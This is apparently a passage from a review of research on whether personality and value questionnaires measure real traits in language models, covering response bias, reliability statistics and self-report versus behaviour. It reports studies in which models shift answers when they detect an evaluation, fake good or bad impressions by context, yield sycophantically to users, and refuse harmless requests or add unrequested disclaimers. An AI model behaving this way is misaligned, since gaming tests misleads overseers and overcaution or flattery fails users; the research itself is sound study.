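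Whether a profile lasts depends on which conditions change. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so the same input always gives the same probabilities, but this stability is rather trivial. Ye and colleagues report that one model can show different traits when the topic or the system instructions change. *Personality testing of large language models* found that scores had limited stability when researchers repeated the tests later.

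Pellert and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they have not shown how a profile affects other tasks. In an early, discouraging comparison, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Quantifying AI Psychology* that the model Mixtral scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the Big Five Inventory but 5 when it wrote responses to realistic scenarios. Psychometricians also dispute whether inventories made for people measure the same thing in models. Pellert and colleagues describe several of their own assumptions as "so far untested".

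### Three strengths of the claim

Researchers who say that a model has a trait can mean very different things. The weakest claim only summarizes the model's outputs. Calling a model agreeable in this sense means that it gave answers scored as agreeable on the inventory. Such a claim is hard to get wrong, but it doesn't explain the answers. Ye and colleagues use trait terms in this descriptive sense, defining a construct in a language model as a "synthetic behavioral manifestation". So do Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, who call a psychological profile "a convenient shorthand" for patterns of answers.

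A bolder claim is that the model has a real disposition, from which its behavior can be predicted. Dry sugar is soluble because it would dissolve in water, and this doesn't require sugar to have a mind. Similarly, an agreeable model should give way even in arguments that researchers haven't tried. Pellert and colleagues hold this view as a hypothesis. They call a model's traits metaphorical but expect them to influence its outputs. Li and colleagues require any psychological dimension to be predictive, and give star signs as an example that fails this requirement. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* rejects the bolder claim, calling a model's personality "contextual and algorithmic, not a dispositional trait".

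None of these works makes the strongest claim, that a trait belongs to a mind, so that an anxious model would really be anxious. Miotto and colleagues write of the values GPT-3 "holds", but conclude only that it has traces of a profile. Fedorinina and colleagues deny that models have consciousness, emotions or intentions.

In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) perhaps come closest to reading bias as a psychological characteristic. Their programme treats language models as participants in psychology experiments on reasoning errors, social interaction, language and learning. They have little faith in questionnaires and think a score describes how a model responds to a particular prompt, not the model in general. They prefer experiments in which models with a certain characteristic should behave differently from models without it, with controls to rule out other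 explanations. They also want researchers to reword classic tasks that a model may have seen in training.

Studies using this approach have already found one clear difference between kinds of bias. GPT-3 made some of the same reasoning errors as people. Newer models have largely stopped making them, although Hagendorff and colleagues caution that the tests may have been in these models' training data. Political leanings have not generally declined in the same way, and in several model families they were stronger in larger models.

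Hagendorff and colleagues defend "thick descriptions", which use psychological terms to explain patterns that a description of the network's internals doesn't adequately explain. They note that the mental terms people use for each other don't correspond to specific sets of brain cells either. This is a good argument for attributing dispositions to models, but a much weaker one for attributing minds to them, because a term like "cautious" can help predict what a model will do whether or not the model experiences anything.

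### What a trait has to do

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that trait scores were poor predictors of behaviour in any particular situation, with correlations seldom above about 0.3. Someone who is honest about money may still cheat in an exam. Critics of traits concluded that situations explain behaviour better than character does.

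Defenders of traits, such as Seymour Epstein, replied that a single act is a bad measure of a person, just as a single item is a bad test. Averages over many occasions are far more consistent. The Spearman–Brown formula shows why:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between people's behaviour on any two occasions, k is the number of occasions, and R is the reliability of the average. If r is only 0.2, the average over 20 occasions still has a reliability of 4/4.8, or about 0.83. People can therefore seem inconsistent from day to day and still differ reliably from one another in the long run.

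GPT-3.5's results on the Political Compass fit this pattern, since it often gave contradictory answers but its overall result was always left-libertarian. A trait should produce a stable average, but averaging preserves every steady influence on the answers, including a tendency to agree with any statement presented. A stable average therefore isn't enough to establish a trait.

Most psychologists now accept that both traits and situations matter. People are quieter at a funeral than at a party, but a talkative person will usually be more talkative than others at both. Similarly, a model's answers can shift a lot between situations and still reflect a trait, as long as models keep their positions relative to one another. Grok and GPT offer some evidence of this. Grok's answers were further right than GPT's in the American voting recommendations, in the *Washington Post*'s test, and on issues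 such as deportation in the Swedish writing tasks. Because the countries, formats and model versions all differed, this is better evidence of a disposition than a hundred repetitions of one questionnaire. But it doesn't show where the difference came from, and two families of models are a very small sample.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later argued that the way a person's behaviour varies across situations can itself be a stable characteristic. One child may become aggressive when teased by other children, another when warned by an adult. Something similar may be true of GPT 5.4 mini, whose answers shifted towards the views of users who favoured immigration but hardly at all towards those of users who wanted to restrict it. If the same asymmetry recurred across topics and prompts, it would count as a disposition even though the answers changed.

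### Personality scores that pass the usual checks

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) checked personality scores much more thoroughly than earlier researchers had. They gave 18 models a 300-item Big Five inventory, the shorter Big Five Inventory and 11 related tests. To get a range of scores from each model, they combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the options. This produced 1,250 simulated respondents and 523,750 answers per model.

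They measured reliability with several statistics, including Cronbach's alpha:

α = (n / (n − 1)) × (1 − Σvᵢ / V)

Here n is the number of items, vᵢ is the variance of item i across respondents, and V is the variance of the total score. Alpha approaches 1 when the items rise and fall together, because V is then much larger than the sum of the vᵢ, and is about 0 when the items are unrelated. Google's base model PaLM 62B scored between −0.55 and 0.67, depending on the trait, while versions tuned to follow instructions mostly scored in the mid to high 0.90s.

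The researchers then checked whether the two inventories agreed. Extraversion on one should correlate strongly with extraversion on the other, and much less with agreeableness. The table gives the average correlation between matching traits for four pairs of models.

| Model | Base version | Version tuned to follow instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 |
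| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Larger tuned models generally did better, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.84, but its scores did not separate different traits well enough. Many of the tuned models' scores were also related to other tests roughly as people's scores are. For example, simulated respondents who scored high on agreeableness scored low on aggression.

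The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, and its published abstract limits the claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". This limit matters because the variance in these formulas comes from giving the same model different prompts, whereas in a study of people it comes from differences between them. Each prompt tells the model to match a description, such as that of an animal-shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli. A high correlation means that if a prompt makes the model answer one inventory like an extravert, it tends to make the model answer the other that way too. The model has a real ability to portray characters, but it could pass all these checks without having any personality of its own.

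Serapio-García and colleagues accordingly write that models "synthesize" personality. They also showed that a prompt can easily change it. Using 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely", they asked models to show a trait at one of nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models tested this way, the scores followed the requested level closely, with average correlations of at least 0.80. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García presents the method as a way to test how well an evaluation predicts real behaviour, a test needed to support the claim that a model has a disposition.

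The base models' failure to show a coherent profile counts against the idea that models acquire traits simply by absorbing human text. However, these models may have absorbed the relevant patterns but be unable to follow a questionnaire's instructions. Serapio-García and colleagues lean towards a related explanation, because the scores improved along with the models' general skill at understanding and following instructions. If this explanation is right, the questionnaires partly measure that skill.

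### Twenty-two models take eleven tests in Russian

In 2026, Fedorinina and colleagues tested 22 models, including GPT-5.5 and two Russian models, using 11 Russian-language inventories of personality, aggression, attachment, anxiety and depression. They ran each test several times on each model at different temperatures. Scores on the main personality questionnaires hardly changed, while those for anxiety and depression varied most. The researchers compare this with people, whose symptoms also vary more than their personality does.

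The comparison depends partly on their statistic, the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A standard deviation of 5 points gives a coefficient of 10% if the mean is 50, but 100% if the mean is 5. Some of the largest values came from symptom scales on which the models scored close to zero. Fedorinina and colleagues urge caution about these values, though they think the variation is real. The experiment changed only the temperature and the run, so it shows that the profiles are stable under repeated sampling, but not whether they would remain stable with different wording or a different order of answers.

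The most striking result was high neuroticism in almost every model. Yet low neuroticism had been reported for Pellert and colleagues' English models, and Ye and colleagues report it for more advanced models. The language could be responsible, since *AIPsychoBench* found that models' scores vary significantly between languages, but the questionnaires and models also differed. The high scores came from the Eysenck Personality Inventory, whose neuroticism scale was among the less stable personality measures. The inventory also includes a "lie scale" to detect people who present themselves too favourably, and 18 of the 22 models had elevated scores on it. In a person, such scores would be a reason to distrust the other answers. Fedorinina and colleagues interpret them as an effect of training models to be safe and sociable.

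The researchers also asked the models to explain their answers. Many described simulating a balanced, hypothetical person. OpenAI's o4-mini replied that it had no real self and wasn't allowed to lie, so it had always answered 1. The researchers note that such explanations may not reflect how a model produced its answers. Still, always answering 1 would give a perfectly stable profile without any underlying trait.

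In a smaller experiment, 15 people took the tests and then gave them to the chatbots they regularly used. Across 40 scales, each person's scores correlated with their chatbot's at between 0.44 and 0.88. The researchers see this as a sign that chatbots partly adapt to their users. However, the scores of an unrelated person and chatbot would also correlate if most people and chatbots scored high on the same scales and low on the others. The experiment would show adaptation only if each person's scores matched those of their own chatbot better than those of other people's chatbots.

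Despite their paper's title, Fedorinina and colleagues use clinical terms only metaphorically. They write that the validity of the scores is uncertain, that the profiles may reflect common patterns in language, and that they didn't test the profiles against behaviour outside the questionnaires. These caveats fit the weakest version of the trait claim, and so does the paper's conclusion that models have "coherent and relatively stable" profiles, as long as "stable" refers to repeated runs.

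### Could values explain the politics?

The trait reading would be most useful if a few general values could explain a model's answers on many political issues. Ye and colleagues report that models including GPT-3.5 and the Llama series tend to favour universalism and benevolence, but also conformity and security, over power and achievement. Ceron and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 model supported the welfare state and environmental protection along with law and order. All three positions would follow from caring about both other people's welfare and social order.

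The same values could also explain why the models generally took no clear side on migration, since universalism favours admitting people and security favours restricting entry. But two opposing values can be made to fit almost any answer once it is known. Values would explain a model's stances only if its value scores predicted its stance on new issues better than its stances on other issues do.

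## Whether psychological tests measure traits in language models

A model's general values can explain its politics only if the questionnaire used to detect them measured values and not the model's way of answering questions. Two models can get the same score for extraversion because both consistently describe themselves as outgoing, or because one does so and the other agrees with almost everything. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (June 2026), Meyer, Garcia and Wulff worked out how much consistent self-description and the tendency to agree each contribute to the differences between models.

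### Trait, response bias and noise

They treat each answer as a combination of the trait, a response bias and random noise:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's position on the trait, b is the response bias and ε is the noise. The value of k is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement counts towards the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed.

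Because the trait moves the answers to two such items in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction, it is possible to calculate both. Let F be the average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, before anybody flips them. The noise mostly averages out, which leaves F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b. Solving these gives:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

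response bias = (F + R)/2 − m

The table applies this to two imaginary respondents on a scale from 1 to 5, whose midpoint is 3.

| | Respondent A | Respondent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward mean (F) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Reverse mean (R) | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Trait | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Response bias | 0 | 1.0 |
| Score from forward items alone | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Score from reverse items alone, after flipping | 4.2 | 2.2 |

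A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, where agreeing raises the trait score, would score A and B the same, although B is near the middle of the trait and mainly has a strong tendency to agree. B would look neurotic on forward-keyed items and calm on reverse-keyed ones, so a researcher could produce either profile by choosing the items.

The same problem affects choice tasks. If option B is always the riskier lottery, a model that always picks B will appear to prefer risk. To distinguish a preference for risk from a preference for the letter B, researchers have to make the risky option A in some problems and B in others.

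### Fifty-six models and twenty-nine instruments

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 post-trained models. Of these, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 were proprietary, including three versions of GPT-5.4. They measured personality with a 300-item Big Five inventory that 20,993 people had already taken, and attitudes to risk with 24 questionnaire scales and tasks from a study of 1,507 people. Counting each Big Five trait separately, they used 29 instruments. In the main test, the models answered each item in a new chat with the temperature at zero.

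People who agreed more with the forward-keyed personality items agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. For example, models that agreed more with statements about worrying also tended to agree more with statements about staying calm.

The share of the variation that comes from response bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between F and R across respondents. It is 0 when respondents differ only in the trait and 1 when they differ only in bias. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, depending on the trait, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five of the models answered every item with the same number, but excluding them only lowers the range to about 78% to 87%.

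The researchers then examined reliability and found that the models' answers appeared less consistent on instruments with a higher proportion of reverse-keyed items. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation was −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52.

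The response model explains why this happens. Once the scorer has flipped the reverse-keyed answers, a respondent's bias raises the score on forward-keyed items and lowers it on reverse-keyed ones. Two items with the same keying therefore have a covariance of σθ² + σb², where σθ² is the variance of the trait and σb² is the variance of the bias, while two items with opposite keying have a covariance of σθ² − σb². If every item is forward-keyed, bias makes the answers look consistent. If half are reversed, the bias terms nearly cancel, leaving mostly the trait variance, which was close to zero for the language models.

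Serapio-García and colleagues had found alphas in the 0.90s on the same 300-item inventory. This doesn't contradict the new result, because those alphas came from one model playing many characters, whereas Meyer and colleagues gave the models no character to play.

Misreading negation does not appear to explain the models' inconsistency, although they often misread it in the European voter-guide statements. The correlations hardly changed when the researchers dropped every reverse-keyed personality item that contained a negation. The link between balanced keying and low consistency also held across ten combinations of prompt format, option order and method of reading the answer, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95.

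Proprietary models showed less bias than open ones, with an average magnitude of 0.23 compared with 0.48 across the instruments that had both forward and reverse items. The proprietary models were typically no more biased than an individual person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, but more weakly. Bias still dominates their scores even though it is sometimes no larger than people's, probably because these models differ very little in the traits themselves. This conclusion is tentative because there were only ten proprietary models. Among the open models, model size made little difference to bias.

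It isn't clear where the bias comes from. Meyer and colleagues doubt that it comes simply from training models to please users, because that should make all of them agree too much, and some disagreed too much. Each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire but less stable across questionnaires and tasks. A supporter of the trait reading could argue that this makes the bias itself a trait, since psychologists studied habitual agreement as a personality variable in people as early as 1960. But such a trait would only describe how a model answers and wouldn't justify calling it anxious or fond of risk.

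### Leanings that models share

The figure of 81% to 90% describes differences between models, so it can't rule out a trait they all share. Suppose ten models all had a true score of 2.0 on a five-point scale from left to right, with response biases between −0.3 and 0.3. Response bias would account for all the variation between them, but every model would still lean left. In the personality data, most models' trait estimates were close to the midpoint, so there was no strong shared trait for the figure to miss. Politics could be different, since most chatbots lean the same way on American political tests.

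Meyer and colleagues didn't include political questions, but some earlier political results have held up under a similar check. Ceron and colleagues kept only the statements on which a model switched its answer when the wording was reversed, and GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 model still matched left-leaning parties best. Many models also score as libertarian on the Political Compass, where agreeing with the social propositions usually counts as right-wing. A habit of agreeing can't explain that result, but a habit of disagreeing could, and some of the 56 models had one. Researchers could test this by pairing every proposition with its opposite and calculating the trait and the bias for each model.

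The study also left out base models, so it can't show whether the bias exists before post-training.

### Whether the answers have a human structure

Researchers can also use factor analysis to find groups of items for which a model's answers rise and fall together. In people, the items of a Big Five inventory form roughly five groups, one for each trait, with the reverse-keyed items in each group moving the opposite way. If a model's answers form different groups, the inventory probably isn't measuring the same traits in the model.

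Psychologists call the underlying requirement measurement invariance. For answers X, a trait level w and a group v, it requires that

F(X | w, v) = F(X | w)

where F is the distribution of answers. In other words, two respondents who are equally extraverted should be equally likely to give any particular answer, whichever group they belong to. Without this, a 4 from a model and a 4 from a person may mean different things.

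Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, first gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. They calculated an "agree bias", which is the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average flipped score on reverse-keyed items. This is twice the response bias in the 2026 study, so respondent B above would have an agree bias of 2.0. The human average was close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and the other two models scored about 1.5.

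The second test required varied answers, but the models' answers hardly varied without further instructions. The researchers therefore told the models to answer a 60-item Big Five inventory as 100 different characters, each with a short description such as "I love to hike". No model's answers fell into the five groups found in people's answers. GPT-4 showed some separation between forward- and reverse-keyed items, and the other two models showed even less.

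They also measured how well the five-trait structure fitted the answers, using an index on which values of 0.95 or more are acceptable. GPT-4 scored between 0.53 and 0.58, depending on whether it could see its earlier answers, and the other models scored 0.36 or less. People also fell short, scoring 0.71 on a slightly different questionnaire. A more detailed structure, which allowed for sub-traits and a habit of agreeing, fitted people's answers almost acceptably, but the calculation produced no solution for any of the models. Llama 2's alpha nevertheless reached 0.94, higher than the human figure of 0.87, but Sühr and colleagues point out that alpha can't be interpreted as reliability when the assumed structure doesn't fit.

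Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, varied the temperature instead of the character. They gave the 60-item HEXACO inventory and a 42-item scale of dark traits, such as sadistic cruelty and a sense of entitlement, to 365 people in Britain and three GPT models. Each model completed the questionnaires about 400 times. Two of the models couldn't have memorized the dark-trait scale, because it was published in December 2021, after their training data ended.

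GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark-trait scale, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had too little in common to analyse. On the HEXACO, people's answers formed mostly sensible groups, while those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 formed mostly arbitrary ones. For both models, the first group consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever their subject. Response bias would produce this pattern if its strength varied from run to run, because it shifts the scores on all reverse-keyed items in the same direction.

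GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than people on sadistic cruelty and on anger over unmet entitlement. Those averages alone might have led to a warning that the model was dangerous, but its scores on all four dark traits also rose with its scores on honesty and humility, with correlations of about 0.4. In people, these correlations were negative, between −0.33 and −0.57. GPT-4's were weakly negative, so a researcher who checked only these correlations could have concluded that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the traits may not exist in these models at all.

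That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The Big Five describe how people differ from one another, and nobody would expect one person who filled in the same inventory 400 times to reproduce that pattern. Peereboom and colleagues accept that their analysis depends on treating a model as a population rather than an individual. The 2023 experiment avoids this problem by using characters, but it tests how well a model imitates differences between people. A model could do that badly and still have dispositions of its own. Meyer and colleagues' design suits the question better because it counts each model as one respondent.

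A program that gives the same answer to every item can also get average scores that look fairly normal for a person. It will score close to 3 on a balanced scale, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, note that people's average Big Five scores range from 2.89 to 3.66 in one large sample. Five of the 56 models in the 2026 study gave the same answer to every item.

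### Answers that make a good impression

Balanced keying can't detect socially desirable answering. A respondent who wants to appear calm will deny worrying and claim to keep cool, and the formulas will score this as low neuroticism with no response bias. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that such answering would show up in their trait estimate, so even the small share of variation they attribute to traits may partly reflect it.

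Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, exposed social desirability bias by varying how many questions a model saw at once. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes and started a new session for each batch. A model had little evidence that it was taking a personality test when it received one item at a time, but plenty when it received 20. The table shows how GPT-4's scores changed with batch size.

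| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty items at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the direction people generally consider desirable, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations. With batches of ten, the shift was 1.06 for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Larger and newer models generally shifted more, so greater ability doesn't solve this problem.

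Further tests suggested that the models were responding to signs of an evaluation. Given five of the items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey shifted its answer to a single item about as much as showing it five items at once. Paraphrasing the items or changing their order made little difference, which is evidence against the models having memorized the answers. Reversing the wording of every item cut the shift roughly in half, so a tendency to agree could explain only part of it.

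However, "social desirability" may not be quite the right description. Developers train assistants to be friendly, careful and even-tempered, and a model that described such an assistant accurately would get the same scores as one that was trying to impress the researcher. Scores differed between one item and 20, so the setting affects the score, but this doesn't establish which score is closer to the truth. The difference also matters for the 2026 study, because its main results came from single items in new chats, the condition in which GPT-4 had scored nearer the middle.

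In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Salecha's co-author Johannes Eichstaedt suggested that models had learned this behaviour from their training text and from training on human feedback. He recommended testing them with economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. But the tasks in Meyer and colleagues' study were at least as vulnerable to response bias as the questionnaires. Games would also need versions that put the generous option in different positions.

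More recent models still change their answers depending on what the test seems to be for. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.3, for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. One prompt described the test as part of an application for a job at a psychological treatment centre, and another described it as part of a court case. Most models scored lower when a good impression would help and higher when a bad one would. The job setting generally had more effect than the court setting, and psychopathy scores changed less consistently than the other two. Human applicants also adjust their answers, so this doesn't show that models lack traits, but it makes a score from a single setting hard to interpret.

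### Tests built for models

None of this proves that models have no dispositions. Meyer and colleagues warn against that conclusion and suggest that stable profiles might appear on tests designed for models. Human tests include items like "I like to go to parties", which assume that the respondent has a body and a social life. Sühr and colleagues compare using human tests on models to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

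Before building better tests, researchers would have to decide whether one respondent is a model, a model with a particular system prompt, or each character the model can play. They would also need a representative sample, which is difficult because thousands of available models are derived from a handful of originals and new versions keep replacing old ones. However, they can repeat a question to the same model with the answers in a different order and no memory of the first attempt, which psychologists can't do with people.

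One early attempt, *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), kept human traits but changed the questions. It introduced TRAIT, a test that expands two short human questionnaires into 8,000 multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. It reports that models have distinct and consistent personalities, which depend heavily on post-training data, and that prompts have only limited success in producing some traits, such as high psychopathy. The limited effect of prompts is some of the better evidence for the trait reading, because it makes the results harder to dismiss as a product of the prompt. But Popa and colleagues also used TRAIT, so its scores can still change with the setting.

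Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, gave up questionnaires altogether. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or morally good the word is, and repeated each rating five times. They then treated each rating as an overall average plus four other parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word effect is the part of a word's rating that the models share, and the model effect is a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The model × word interaction is how far a model's rating of a particular word differs from what those two effects predict. Suppose the models give "thunder" an average of 6 for excitement, and one model usually rates words half a point above average. We would expect that model to give "thunder" 6.5. If it consistently gives 8, the extra 1.5 points belong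 to the interaction.

This interaction accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, far more than chance would produce. The share ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how strongly a word is associated with one gender. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the other scales than from other models' ratings. So models seem to differ in stable ways that response bias can't explain. They differed most on gender, a central topic in research that treats bias as a defect. It is less clear whether these differences resemble a personality. A model might simply have learned a slightly different meaning for a word, and Kriegmair and Wulff haven't tested whether the differences affect what models do.

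For politics, Meyer and colleagues point to a method by Faulborn and colleagues. It collects free-text responses to many paraphrases of the same proposition, classifies the stance in each, and models the effect of the wording separately.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is the most direct test of the idea. Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The models rated statements about themselves in 240 items and chose what to do in a scenario in the other 60. Factor analysis of the statements produced five traits that didn't match the Big Five, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The statements formed the same groups in both halves of the data, and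 mostly still did when Contreras left out one developer's models at a time. Each trait had high internal consistency, with an alpha of at least 0.93.

By the standards of the earlier critiques, these results are weaker than they look. The boldness and verbosity scales kept few reverse-keyed items, so a habit of agreeing could have raised their alphas. The overall fit was at best 0.65 on the kind of index that Sühr and colleagues had used to criticise the human inventories, although Contreras argues that the fact that the same groups kept appearing is better evidence. A more serious problem is that the scenarios and the statements covered the same kinds of behaviour but ranked the models in unrelated ways (an average correlation of −0.07). When 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary responses, their ratings also correlated only weakly with the models' scores (0.09 on average). The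 highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, and with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

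## Whether what models say about themselves predicts what they do

If a questionnaire measures a trait, its scores should predict behaviour outside the questionnaire. Contreras found only a weak link between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their responses, which is evidence against the view that the scores measure traits. The use of questionnaires designed for humans can't explain this result. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, where models' own scores correlated at −0.14 with people's ratings, even though people and AI judges largely agreed about which models were overcautious. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

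### Broad traits and particular acts

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation. They then adapted four experiments from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would earn a reward and others a penalty.
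- **Social bias:** it matched good and bad words with names typical of different groups.
- **Honesty:** it answered factual questions, rated its confidence, and rated it again on review.
- **Sycophancy:** it answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after reading a user's conflicting opinion.

Each model completed the full set of tests 27 times, under different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds. Research on people suggests a direction for most of the associations between traits and tasks. Agreeable people, for instance, tend to conform more. In the models, only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the human direction, when chance would give 50%. The largest models matched the human direction more often, GPT-4o in 68% of cases and Qwen3 235B in 82%, but only Qwen was clearly above chance.

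Prompting a model to be agreeable changed its questionnaire answers much more than its behaviour. Self-reported agreeableness distinguished the agreeable persona from the default one very well, with a regression coefficient of 3.95, while the coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03. With other wordings of the persona, the sycophancy coefficient was at most 0.32.

These results are stronger evidence against the questionnaires than against the idea that models have traits. The associations come from small differences in how one model answers under different settings. If a model is equally agreeable in all 27 runs, its score hardly varies and can't correlate with anything, even if the trait is real. A better test is whether models that describe themselves differently also behave differently.

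Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared what 25 models say about themselves with what they do. They took statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as claims about the advice a model gives. They then used a language model to write everyday dilemmas in which one action fitted the statement and the other went against it. Human reviewers approved 2,262 of these dilemmas. The models had to recommend one action in their own words.

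The comparison of self-description with advice used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that common sense wouldn't determine the answer. All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. That rate doesn't necessarily show that a model is impulsive, because it depends on which dilemmas the set contains. A more serious problem is that the self-descriptions often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait than others.

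### Intentions about a single task

Mischel pointed out that broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked, in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, whether *The Personality Illusion* had used the wrong instrument. They turned to the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which holds that the best predictor of an act is the person's intention to perform that act. The intention depends on their attitude towards the act, what they think others expect, and how much control they feel they have. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

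A Big Five item might ask whether the respondent is generally cautious, while an item based on Ajzen's theory asks whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully in a specific game. Kocielnik and colleagues gave both kinds of questionnaire, along with versions of the same four tasks, to 11 models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each questionnaire based on Ajzen's theory asked about one of two contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The prompts contained no instruction to act on the answers.

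When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, models' answers about a specific behaviour predicted that behaviour about as well as people's answers do, with an average correlation of 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing on these tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

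Models varied widely around the average of 0.40. Across all four tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.75 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.53, meaning the latter's answers tended to predict the opposite of what it did.

### The same questions in a separate conversation

A correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour later in the same conversation has two possible explanations. A lasting state of the model, fixed by training, may shape both, or the questionnaire may prime the behaviour. The questionnaire is still part of the text that the model conditions on when the task begins, so a model that has just endorsed independent judgement may go on to judge independently in the task.

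The trait interpretation requires a lasting state that exists before anyone asks about it and persists after the questions are gone. If priming explains the correlation, the questionnaire caused the behaviour it was meant to predict, and a different questionnaire could have caused the opposite behaviour.

To tell these explanations apart, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, keeping the system prompt, temperature and random seed the same. The last column of the table shows the correlation between the models' behaviour in the two set-ups.

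| Task (and what the questionnaire measured) | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty (attitude) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (intention) | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking (intention) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias (intention) | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between what models said about themselves and what they did disappeared once the questionnaire was out of view, which is strong evidence of priming. The models described themselves in much the same way in both set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour changed. In Qwen3 235B, the correlation between behaviour with and without the questionnaire was −0.96, an almost complete reversal.

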